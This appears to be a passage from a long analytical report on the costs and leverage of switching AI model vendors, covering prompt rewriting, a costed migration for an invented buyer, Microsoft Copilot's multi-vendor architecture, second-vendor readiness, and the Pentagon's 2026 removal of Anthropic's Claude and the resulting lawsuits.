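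Automatic rewriting can also make a prompt worse. When Wang and colleagues used MIPROv2, a popular tool, to tune a prompt for o4-mini, the model's score on one set of basic programming problems fell from 79.09% to 15.95%. Casey and colleagues found that none of the methods Verint tried, which were MIPROv2, an Amazon tool and manual changes, produced a prompt clearly better than the original. A buyer can limit the harm by keeping the old prompt if the new one does worse, but it needs reliable tests to notice the difference.

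AI coding assistants do not seem to have made developers migrate promptly. Of the changes Kim studied, 43% listed an assistant as co-author, yet most migrations still came after the model had shut down. Kim does not compare changes made with and without an assistant, so the figure does not show how much time assistants saved. Many developers may have missed the retirement notice, and faster rewriting would not solve that.

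### Dividing the $4 million

None of these studies prices a full change of vendor for a company like the invented buyer, so any division of its $4 million has to rest on assumptions. At $20,000 for each month of one person's work, the total represents 200 months of work. A plausible division is:

| Layer | Cost | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | $0.3 million | Rewording instructions and repairing output formats |
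| Fine-tuned model | $0.7 million | Preparing examples and training a replacement |
| Agents, tools and memory | $1.2 million | Rebuilding vendor-run steps, exporting memory and indexing documents again |
| Testing | $1.0 million | Grading answers and investigating tasks that got worse |
| Approvals and staff | $0.8 million | Security and legal review, training and extra supervision |

Prompts receive the smallest share because they usually need few changes and often work tolerably without any. The agent receives the largest share because the vendor is assumed to store the agent's memory and run part of its logic. If the buyer had kept both in its own systems, that share might be half as large. Moving current conversation histories costs too little to list separately.

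If AI did three quarters of the work in the first three layers, their combined cost would fall from $2.2 million to $0.55 million, and the total switching cost would fall to $2.35 million. The threshold for leaving, which also includes the present vendor's $2 million advantage, would fall from $6 million to $4.35 million. Even if AI did all the work in those layers at no cost, the company would still spend $1.8 million on testing, approvals and staff, so the threshold would be $3.8 million.

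## Microsoft Copilot and the design of systems that can change models

A company can design its software so that another model can take over, which lowers its switching cost before it has any reason to leave a vendor. Microsoft did this on a large scale with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models until September 2025. A year later it also used models from Anthropic and from Microsoft itself.

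### How Copilot gained more vendors

*Expanding Model Choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Microsoft, 2025) announced that customers could select Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and the customer's own files. In Copilot Studio, where companies build agents, they could also select Claude Sonnet 4 and give different steps to different vendors' models. Copilot kept OpenAI's models. Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems, under Anthropic's terms, and only for customers whose administrators opted in. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft would pay for access to Claude through Amazon's cloud, which competes with Microsoft's, although it could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost.

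In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft replaced Anthropic's terms with its own and turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe. On December 9, 2026, Microsoft is due to turn it on by default in the EU (Topedia Blog, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026) and the UK (Constantin, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, 2026).

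Users can often choose the model themselves. Word's menu offers two Claude models, OpenAI's GPT and an automatic setting, though Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* found only the automatic setting in some other parts of the program. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Model Council, a Researcher mode that gives the same question to GPT and Claude and summarizes where their reports differ.

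Most Office users let Microsoft choose the model. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter summarizing an interview in The Information, explains that the automatic setting uses a router to pick the cheapest model that can do the job well enough. Microsoft has switched some features to its own models where they cost less or keep data in the required region. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that OpenAI and Anthropic models still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July 2026.

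Some Copilot features have depended on a single vendor. In June 2026 the analyst Berry's *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (2026) listed two that ran only on Claude: Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, and the AI in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. Both stopped working if a customer turned Anthropic off. By September Cowork also offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to the blogger rquickenden's *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (2026). In November Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 for Cowork, and nine days later Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

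Microsoft's public explanation is that customers should have the best model for each task. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, repeated it in November 2026, writing in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that "the best model for a task can change." Press reports add a second motive. In *Microsoft to Buy AI From Anthropic in Partial Shift From OpenAI*, Holmes described the purchase as Microsoft's biggest step to reduce its reliance on OpenAI.

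Parekh reports that in the summer of 2025 customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna proposed paying for Claude, and Microsoft's commercial chief objected to the price. Demonstrations of Claude's better spreadsheets and slides persuaded the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Lamanna also worried that building for one model too long would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors", which is one way switching costs build up.

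When OpenAI's models later caught up with Anthropic's, Lamanna had Copilot's agent mode rely more on OpenAI again because those models cost Microsoft nothing extra. Microsoft has changed how much work each vendor gets but has not dropped either one, so it has not tested leaving one completely.

### What changed for OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement a month after Claude arrived in Copilot. The new terms, which Microsoft (2025) published in *The Next Chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership*, let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with other partners. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. In *The Next Phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership*, Microsoft (2026) announced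 that its license to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive and that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

Neither announcement connects these terms to Copilot's use of Claude. OpenAI was also reorganizing as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which gave both companies a separate reason to renegotiate. Each side gained some freedom and gave some up, so it is hard to identify a concession that Microsoft won by having an alternative. The renegotiation may also be partly a cause of Microsoft's alternatives, since Stan credits it with freeing Microsoft to build competing models.

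There is even less evidence about safety conduct. Neither announcement reports any change in how OpenAI tests or secures its models. The October terms allow OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, but Microsoft does not present this as a safety measure. The terms mention safety once, where they extend Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". None of the reasons given for adding Claude concerned OpenAI's safety conduct. Microsoft may have raised such concerns in private, but there is no public evidence that it used its new alternative to press OpenAI for safer behavior.

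Microsoft would also have been in an odd position to do so. It could use OpenAI's models in Copilot at no extra cost, so moving that work to Claude probably took little revenue from OpenAI and added to Microsoft's own bills. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. Any serious harm to OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft.

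Microsoft's position with Anthropic is closer to that of an ordinary large customer. It is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, by Parekh's account, and can move some of that work to models that cost it much less. A threat to take Copilot's business elsewhere over safety conduct would probably influence Anthropic more than OpenAI.

### The parts of a model-agnostic architecture

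A much smaller company can build the same ability to switch models. The central part of the invented buyer's customer-service application would be a gateway, a layer of software that accepts requests in one format and passes them to any of several models. When a customer asks for a refund, the application sends the gateway the name of the task, the customer's message and a list of the tools the model may call. The gateway looks up which model currently handles refunds, adds that vendor's credentials, converts the request into the vendor's format and later converts the reply back. To change the model, an engineer edits one entry in a table instead of every part of the program that calls a model. LiteLLM, which Besanson mentions, is one such product, and some companies write their own.

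A gateway only makes the formats alike, and a prompt written for one model can do worse on another. The company therefore stores a separate version of the prompt for each model under the same task name. "Refund request" might have one prompt for Claude and another for GPT, each with a version number and its latest test results. Keeping the refund rules in a shared text that all the prompts include lets an engineer change a rule once instead of in every version.

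The company uses its own test suite to decide whether a model is good enough. The suite might contain 2,000 past messages with approved outcomes and set a minimum standard for each task. For example, the agent might have to complete 97% of valid refunds, never exceed the limit in the refund policy and always return output that the software can read. The standards should describe what the business needs. If engineers check only whether a new model answers as the old one did, they will reject good models for differences that no customer would mind.

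The company keeps logs and training examples in its own storage. For each conversation, it saves the message, the documents retrieved, the tool calls, the reply and any corrections by staff. It can use those corrections as new test cases and, if it fine-tunes a replacement model, as training examples. A vendor's dashboard may show much of the same information, but the company could lose access to it after leaving the vendor.

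Tools should connect through open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, so that the refund server works with either vendor's model. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) compares the alternative with Oracle's database business. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works on any vendor's product, but Oracle also offered PL/SQL, a more powerful language that only its own databases could run. Customers wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and had to rewrite them if they left Oracle. Messer is a founder with a commercial interest in the argument, but the comparison fits agents well, because a company can use an open standard for its tools and still come to depend on a vendor's own additions around it.

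Failover rules determine when the gateway automatically switches models. For example, it might retry a failed request once, then send it to the second vendor, and move all traffic if more than 5% of requests fail within five minutes. Agents need an extra safeguard because if the first model issues a refund and then fails before reporting success, the second may start the task again and pay the customer twice. The refund server can prevent this by giving each refund a unique identifier and rejecting duplicates. A safety breach calls for a slower rule than an outage, because people have to judge whether the vendor's conduct justifies leaving.

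The ability to reroute requests can discourage vendors from giving competing applications slower or less reliable service. OpenAI and Anthropic may gain from doing this because they sell access to their models and also build workplace applications. In Besanson's model, a vendor does this only if the extra profit from its own application exceeds *pρη*/*q*, the access fees it would lose at the margin. Here *p* is the price of access, *ρ* is the probability that a rival buys it, *q* is the quality of service the rival receives, and *η* measures how strongly rivals' purchases respond to that quality. Gateways increase *η*, which makes poor service less profitable. This works because buyers can measure delays and errors, but they can seldom measure safety conduct in the same way.

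### How ready the second vendor is

Many companies say they have a second vendor, but how prepared they are to switch can vary widely. Some have only signed a contract and perhaps completed a legal review. They haven't run their application on the second vendor's model, so the prompts, agents and tests would all need work after a breach. The contract's usage allowance may also be too small for the company's full traffic. That limit matters most in a crisis, when many of the first vendor's customers may be trying to move to the same rival.

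Other companies run their full test suite on the second vendor's models every few months and fix whatever fails. They find out early when the vendor has retired a model or a prompt no longer works. However, the tests cover only the problems someone thought to include, and staff still have no experience with the second model's mistakes.

A live second vendor handles part of the real work, perhaps a tenth of conversations. Customers then supply unusual cases, staff learn where the model goes wrong, and engineers see how it performs at busy times. The company can raise the second vendor's share in stages and return to the earlier split if something breaks. It still has to do this preparation separately for each task. In June 2026, Copilot had two live vendors for Researcher but only one for Cowork, so Microsoft could have replaced Claude much more easily in Researcher than in Cowork.

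For the invented buyer, plausible figures might be:

| Second vendor | Yearly cost | Switching cost | Threshold for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| On paper | $0.05 million | $3.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Tested regularly | $0.2 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Live | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |

These figures are assumptions, like the original $4 million. A contract alone saves only some of the legal and security review. Regular testing removes half of the switching cost because engineers have already adapted the prompts and most of the agent. If the second vendor is already live, the remaining $1 million pays for training the fine-tuned model on recent examples, moving the rest of the agent's memory, testing tasks that vendor has never handled and supervising staff through the change.

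The figures also apply only if the company designed the application for two vendors from the start. If the company built it around one, it must do much of the $3 million conversion before it has a live alternative, and it would pay for that work whether or not a breach occurred.

### What the second vendor costs

The $0.5 million a year could consist of four items. One engineer to maintain the gateway and the second set of prompts costs $240,000, at the earlier rate of $20,000 a month. Repeating the tests, including having people grade some answers, costs $120,000. Reviewing the second vendor's security and contract each year costs $50,000. The company also loses part of its volume discount. If it moves $500,000 of its $5 million in usage and the first vendor raises the price of the remaining $4.5 million by 2%, the company pays another $90,000. The total excludes the second vendor's fees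 because they replace fees the company would have paid to the first.

The loss from using only features that both vendors offer is harder to price. The company might have to give up one vendor's memory service or a convenient way of searching documents. This makes leaving easier partly by reducing *A*, the present vendor's advantage, but *A* falls because the company is making worse use of the better model. A sensible compromise is to use a feature that only one vendor offers when the company has a tolerable substitute for it, and to test the application with the feature turned off. Microsoft accepted some dependence of this kind when it released Cowork on Claude alone and added OpenAI's models later.

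Microsoft's spending on Claude gives some idea of how the costs can grow. Berry expected the expense of a second vendor to push Microsoft towards charging Copilot customers for usage as well as per user. But some of the $2 billion Microsoft pays Anthropic buys better results, so not all of it is the cost of having an alternative.

### Buying through a cloud provider

A cloud marketplace offers several vendors' models through one account. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through its cloud, and since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors too. A buyer that already uses a marketplace can often try another vendor without negotiating a new contract or setting up separate passwords, permissions and billing, and what it spends may count towards its existing spending commitment. This removes much of the approvals work in the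 earlier estimate. The buyer still needs to test its prompts and agents because models behave differently.

The same conveniences tie the buyer to the cloud. The buyer's documents, logs, permissions and perhaps its gateway all sit with one provider, which can raise prices or drop a model. Berry likewise concludes that Copilot moves the risk of lock-in from the model vendor to Microsoft's platform. The buyer can reduce this risk by keeping its prompts and tests in ordinary files and running a gateway that also works outside that cloud.

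Cloud providers have a stake in which model a customer uses. Copilot's router looks for the cheapest adequate model, and OpenAI's models are cheaper for Microsoft than they would be for almost anyone else. A customer that leaves the automatic setting on may therefore send more work to OpenAI without deciding to. Besanson judges that adopting several models has made Microsoft less likely to favor particular ones, but describes this restraint as voluntary.

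Buying through an intermediary also changes the buyer's contractual rights. Since January 2026, companies that use Claude in Copilot have used it under Microsoft's terms instead of Anthropic's, so they would need to get any right to end the deal over Anthropic's safety conduct from Microsoft. An administrator can already turn Claude off for the whole company, which makes it very easy to leave the vendor. But Berry notes that Claude comes with the Copilot license at no extra charge, so the customer gets no money back. The customer may also lose features, and Anthropic loses only what Microsoft would have paid for that customer's use.

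### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is one that others can download and run with the developer's permission. A buyer that keeps a copy of the model, or of a version it has fine-tuned, can go on using it after the developer changes its prices, withdraws the model or goes out of business.

This makes an open model good insurance for simple, stable work. The invented buyer could fine-tune one to sort incoming messages and save most of the $0.7 million it would cost to replace its present fine-tuned model. Running the agent on an open model is harder to justify if the results are much worse. Suppose the best open model were worth $3 million a year less to the company than its present vendor's. Even with a switching cost of only $1 million, the threshold for moving everything to it would be $3 million × 2 years + $1 million = $7 million, compared with $3 million for moving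 to the live second vendor. Messer writes that the gap in capability between the best open and closed models has nearly closed. If that holds for refunds and customer messages, the company will see this in its own tests, and the threshold will be much lower.

An open model is most useful when the buyer objects to every closed vendor or when several become unavailable together. But the model's developer may have tested it less carefully than a closed vendor would, and nobody can recall the weights after release. The buyer also takes over work that a closed vendor normally does, such as securing the system and watching for misuse. A company that left its vendor over careless releases would need to check whether the open model's developer had been any more careful.

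### The invented buyer with a live alternative

With the live second vendor in place, the hypothetical buyer would leave if escaping the breach were worth more than 1 × 2 + 1 = $3 million to it, half the earlier figure. This ignores the small share of its traffic that has already moved. The current vendor's advantage accounts for $2 million of the $3 million, and better software design can't remove it.

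This calculation leaves out the $0.5 million a year that the company pays to keep a second vendor available. The company cannot recover what it spent in earlier years. If it always intends to have two vendors, its future spending will also be about the same whether it stays or leaves, because after leaving it would have to qualify a replacement. The annual cost belongs in the earlier decision about whether to have a second vendor at all.

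The company would weigh the arrangement's cost, $1 million over the two-year contract, against what it would save when leaving. If a breach were serious enough to make it leave anyway, having the live vendor would save $3 million, so the arrangement would pay for itself only if the chance of such a breach were above one in three. The gain is smaller for milder breaches. If escaping the breach is worth $4 million, a company with a live alternative gains $1 million by leaving, while a company without one stays and puts up with the breach. Few buyers would put the chance of a serious safety breach as high as one in three, so they are more likely to pay for a second vendor as protection against outages, price rises and retired models, and to gain some leverage over safety as a by-product.

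Sharing work between vendors also reduces what the first vendor loses if the buyer leaves. The buyer's departure would have cost it $5 million in profit over two years. If a tenth of the work has already gone elsewhere, the loss is $4.5 million. The $100 million change in conduct is then worth making financially only if at least 23 such buyers would otherwise leave, up from just over twenty. With an even split, the loss is $2.5 million and the number rises above forty. But more buyers can credibly threaten to leave once each has a working alternative, and a buyer can move part of its work as a warning without ending the contract.

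A lower threshold matters most to a buyer that cares about harm to others. In the earlier example, where leaving had a one-in-twenty chance of changing the vendor's conduct, the buyer would leave only if it weighed outsiders' losses at more than 0.6 of its own. Halving the cost of leaving to $3 million lowers that figure to 0.3.

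## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided to stop buying from Anthropic because the company would not drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. The department relied on Claude as its only frontier model for classified work and had no tested second vendor. It had its own engineers, several rival vendors eager to replace Claude, and far more money than the invented buyer, but the removal still took about seven months. The lawsuits that followed put much of the story on the public record.

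### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first frontier model to run inside the government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic supplied it there through Amazon's cloud and Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for the military. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

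By early 2026 many people at the Pentagon used Claude in their daily work. Staff searched large datasets with it, and developers wrote software with its coding tool, Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps select targets, contained prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, describes Claude as a key part of the US campaign in Iran because Maven relied on it. Other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, so the Pentagon depended on Claude even where it had no contract with Anthropic.

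The Pentagon was in one respect less dependent on its vendor than an ordinary customer. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it organized a replacement.

### The two restrictions

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. Anthropic's terms for the military had always contained these two restrictions, and they already allowed offensive cyber operations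 and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the dispute was over a promise in a contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

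The Pentagon's case was mainly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later gave the example of a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders proposed that officials call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage terms.

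On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

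### When the designation took effect

News reports date the designation anywhere from February 27 to March 5, because the government acted in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. |
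| March 2 | Michael completed a four-page memorandum explaining the alleged risk. |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally made the designation. |
| March 4 | Anthropic received a letter informing it of the decision. |
| March 5 | The Pentagon announced the designation, and its chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. |

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, acting under two laws. The court in California reviewed the determination made under section 3252 of the military procurement code. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an appeals court order that also dates the determination under section 4713 of the general procurement code to March 3. In its petition to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the determination from Hegseth's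 public directive of February 27. Fortune (2026) carried the Pentagon's March 5 statement that the designation was "effective immediately," which explains why March 5 also appears as its date.

The Pentagon had until about the end of August to remove Claude. Six months from Trump's order was August 27, and 180 days from the chief information officer's memorandum was September 1.

Hegseth's announcement also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work. According to DW, Amodei replied that companies could still use Claude on projects unrelated to the Pentagon. The court later agreed that Hegseth had no authority to impose this wider ban.

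### Removing Claude from different systems

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service on February 27. The government's personnel office blocked access the same day, and Claude was unavailable at the Treasury by the end of the following week. Blocking staff from a general-purpose assistant is quick because they can do the work another way or go without, but the Pentagon had built Claude into systems that other people's work depended on.

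Replacing the model in those systems meant rebuilding the software around it. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to put another model into Maven and rewrite parts of the software. Developers who had created agents to sift through large amounts of data expected to lose them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

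Every replacement also needed approval to run on military networks, so a system could pass all its engineers' tests and still have to wait. One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months for replacing an existing system with a new one. Even a new version of Claude had needed security testing and independent evaluation before the Pentagon approved it for operations.

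Meanwhile, staff had to work without the tool they knew. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel for some searches Claude used to do. An IT contractor complained that the Pentagon's career technology staff had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" and now had to take it away. The earlier estimate counted retraining as a staff cost, and the Pentagon had to retrain people during a war.

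Some users also resisted. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline.

Waiting made sense for an office that thought the dispute might be settled. Suppose replacing Claude would cost an office $1 million, going back would cost another $1 million, and the office put the chance of a settlement at one half. Switching at once would cost $1.5 million on average, while waiting would cost $0.5 million, provided the later move was no more expensive. Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here," but the people who chose to wait did not know this.

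### Forecasts and the outcome

Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 an official confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a story by the BBC's Spanish service that Acento republished (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

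| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six months for the whole phase-out | Trump and Hegseth, February 27 | Missed by about five weeks |
| More than a month before the move began | Stanley, mid-March | Testing of replacements continued in June |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders, March | Announced end after seven months |
| The end of September for the last 10% | Michael, September 10 | Confirmed on October 5 |

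The political deadline therefore allowed much less time than the contractor's estimate. Saunders may have been describing the normal process, which a department that certifies its own systems can speed up when its leaders insist. Claude's removal does not prove that every replacement was in place, since an office can stop using one model before it has approval for another. The Pentagon has not published a list of the systems that moved. Michael's 90% might refer to systems, users or the volume of requests, and the remaining 10% could include some of the hardest work.

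Michael said that all of Palantir's work on Maven, the most important system, had moved off Claude "months ago." But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering until the week before October 5. Maven does this kind of work. If those people were describing Maven, Michael was wrong or was counting only part of it. They may instead have been describing the remaining 10%, in which case both accounts could be true.

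The BBC reported that the reason for the delay was unclear. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The summary puts the delay at about two months, but October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August.

A court ruling may have contributed to the delay. On March 26 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252, on which the Pentagon had based its removal instruction. The Pentagon could still change vendors, and the separate designation under section 4713 stayed in force, but the ruling gave anyone who wanted to delay a legal reason to do so. The five weeks therefore do not measure only how hard Claude was to replace.

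### The replacements

The Pentagon had no trouble finding other vendors. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses, but after a public backlash it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Smaller companies also benefited. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, describes generals and investors calling defense startups that had struggled for attention.

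On August 31, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic had once hoped to offer Claude on the platform, which now had three rival vendors.

Michael acknowledged that the Pentagon should have done this earlier. He called its reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic," since any vendor's model might fall behind. If the Pentagon had already been using two vendors in Maven, it would have had much less to rebuild.

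The Pentagon has several AI vendors, but it wants the same usage terms from all of them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause makes it easier to move work between vendors, because the Pentagon does not have to check whether each one permits the task. It also excludes any vendor with Anthropic's restrictions.

Michael said that users were happy with the change, and that people working in Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. But in March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Other staff and contractors also considered Claude superior, though neither side produced test results.

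The two accounts are also six months apart, a long time in this market. Users in September were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the military had approved, which may have been several months old. Michael had an obvious interest in declaring the break with Anthropic a success, since he had negotiated it. The contractors had a reason to complain because they had to do the extra work.

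At a defense conference in September, another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government computers. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude might have been just as limited there, so the remark is stronger evidence that the tools around a model matter than that Claude is better than ChatGPT.

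### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the temporary order of March 26 and, on August 27, ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims before her. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

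Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. By August the government had conceded that the technology was no riskier than comparable models from other vendors. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly tamper with a future version and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin doubted that officials believed this, partly because Michael had kept negotiating after the designation and other officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company in April. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos around that time.

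The second case went better for the government. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rejected Anthropic's challenge on September 25 by a vote of two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under the law and the Constitution because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

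Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the decision would threaten every defense contractor. The court had not decided on the request by late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

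This litigation does not challenge the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, and her orders did not stop it from ending its contracts lawfully. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work elsewhere if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead.

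It is unclear when the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic ended. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon canceled them after the designation. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin replied that this was a result of her temporary order. A buyer can evidently stop depending on a vendor well before or well after their contract ends.

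### What each side could do to the other

The Pentagon had strong leverage by the ordinary tests of exit, because it could leave Anthropic, though with difficulty, and its departure could hurt the company. The loss of its own contract, worth up to $200 million over two years, was the smaller part of that harm. Anthropic told the court that the designation and the wider restrictions, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." If that meant at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the contract's full value.

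Anthropic had an incentive to stress its losses in a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut the estimate. Before Lin's order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's valuation still rose during the dispute. The California order prevented the full restrictions from taking effect, so nobody knows how much they would have cost the company.

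There is no public evidence that either the threat of February 24 or the loss itself made Anthropic drop either restriction, and Vincent reported on October 21 that the two sides were still at an impasse. The Pentagon had won its concessions earlier, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, when Anthropic agreed to remove most of its other restrictions. The prospect of more business may have helped, although the record does not show why Anthropic agreed.

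The earlier comparison of a vendor's lost profit with the cost of changing its conduct does not describe Anthropic well. Deleting two clauses would have cost it almost nothing, but Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" do it. A vendor that values a principle very highly will accept losses that would make a vendor interested only in profit change its conduct. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse. Its reputation for caution could attract other customers and employees, and it may have expected the courts to block the blacklist.

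A vendor has less reason to give in to a threat if it expects to be punished anyway. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could have secretly altered its model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. But the government had not yet made that argument to Anthropic in February, when Hegseth presented a plain choice between accepting the terms and being punished.

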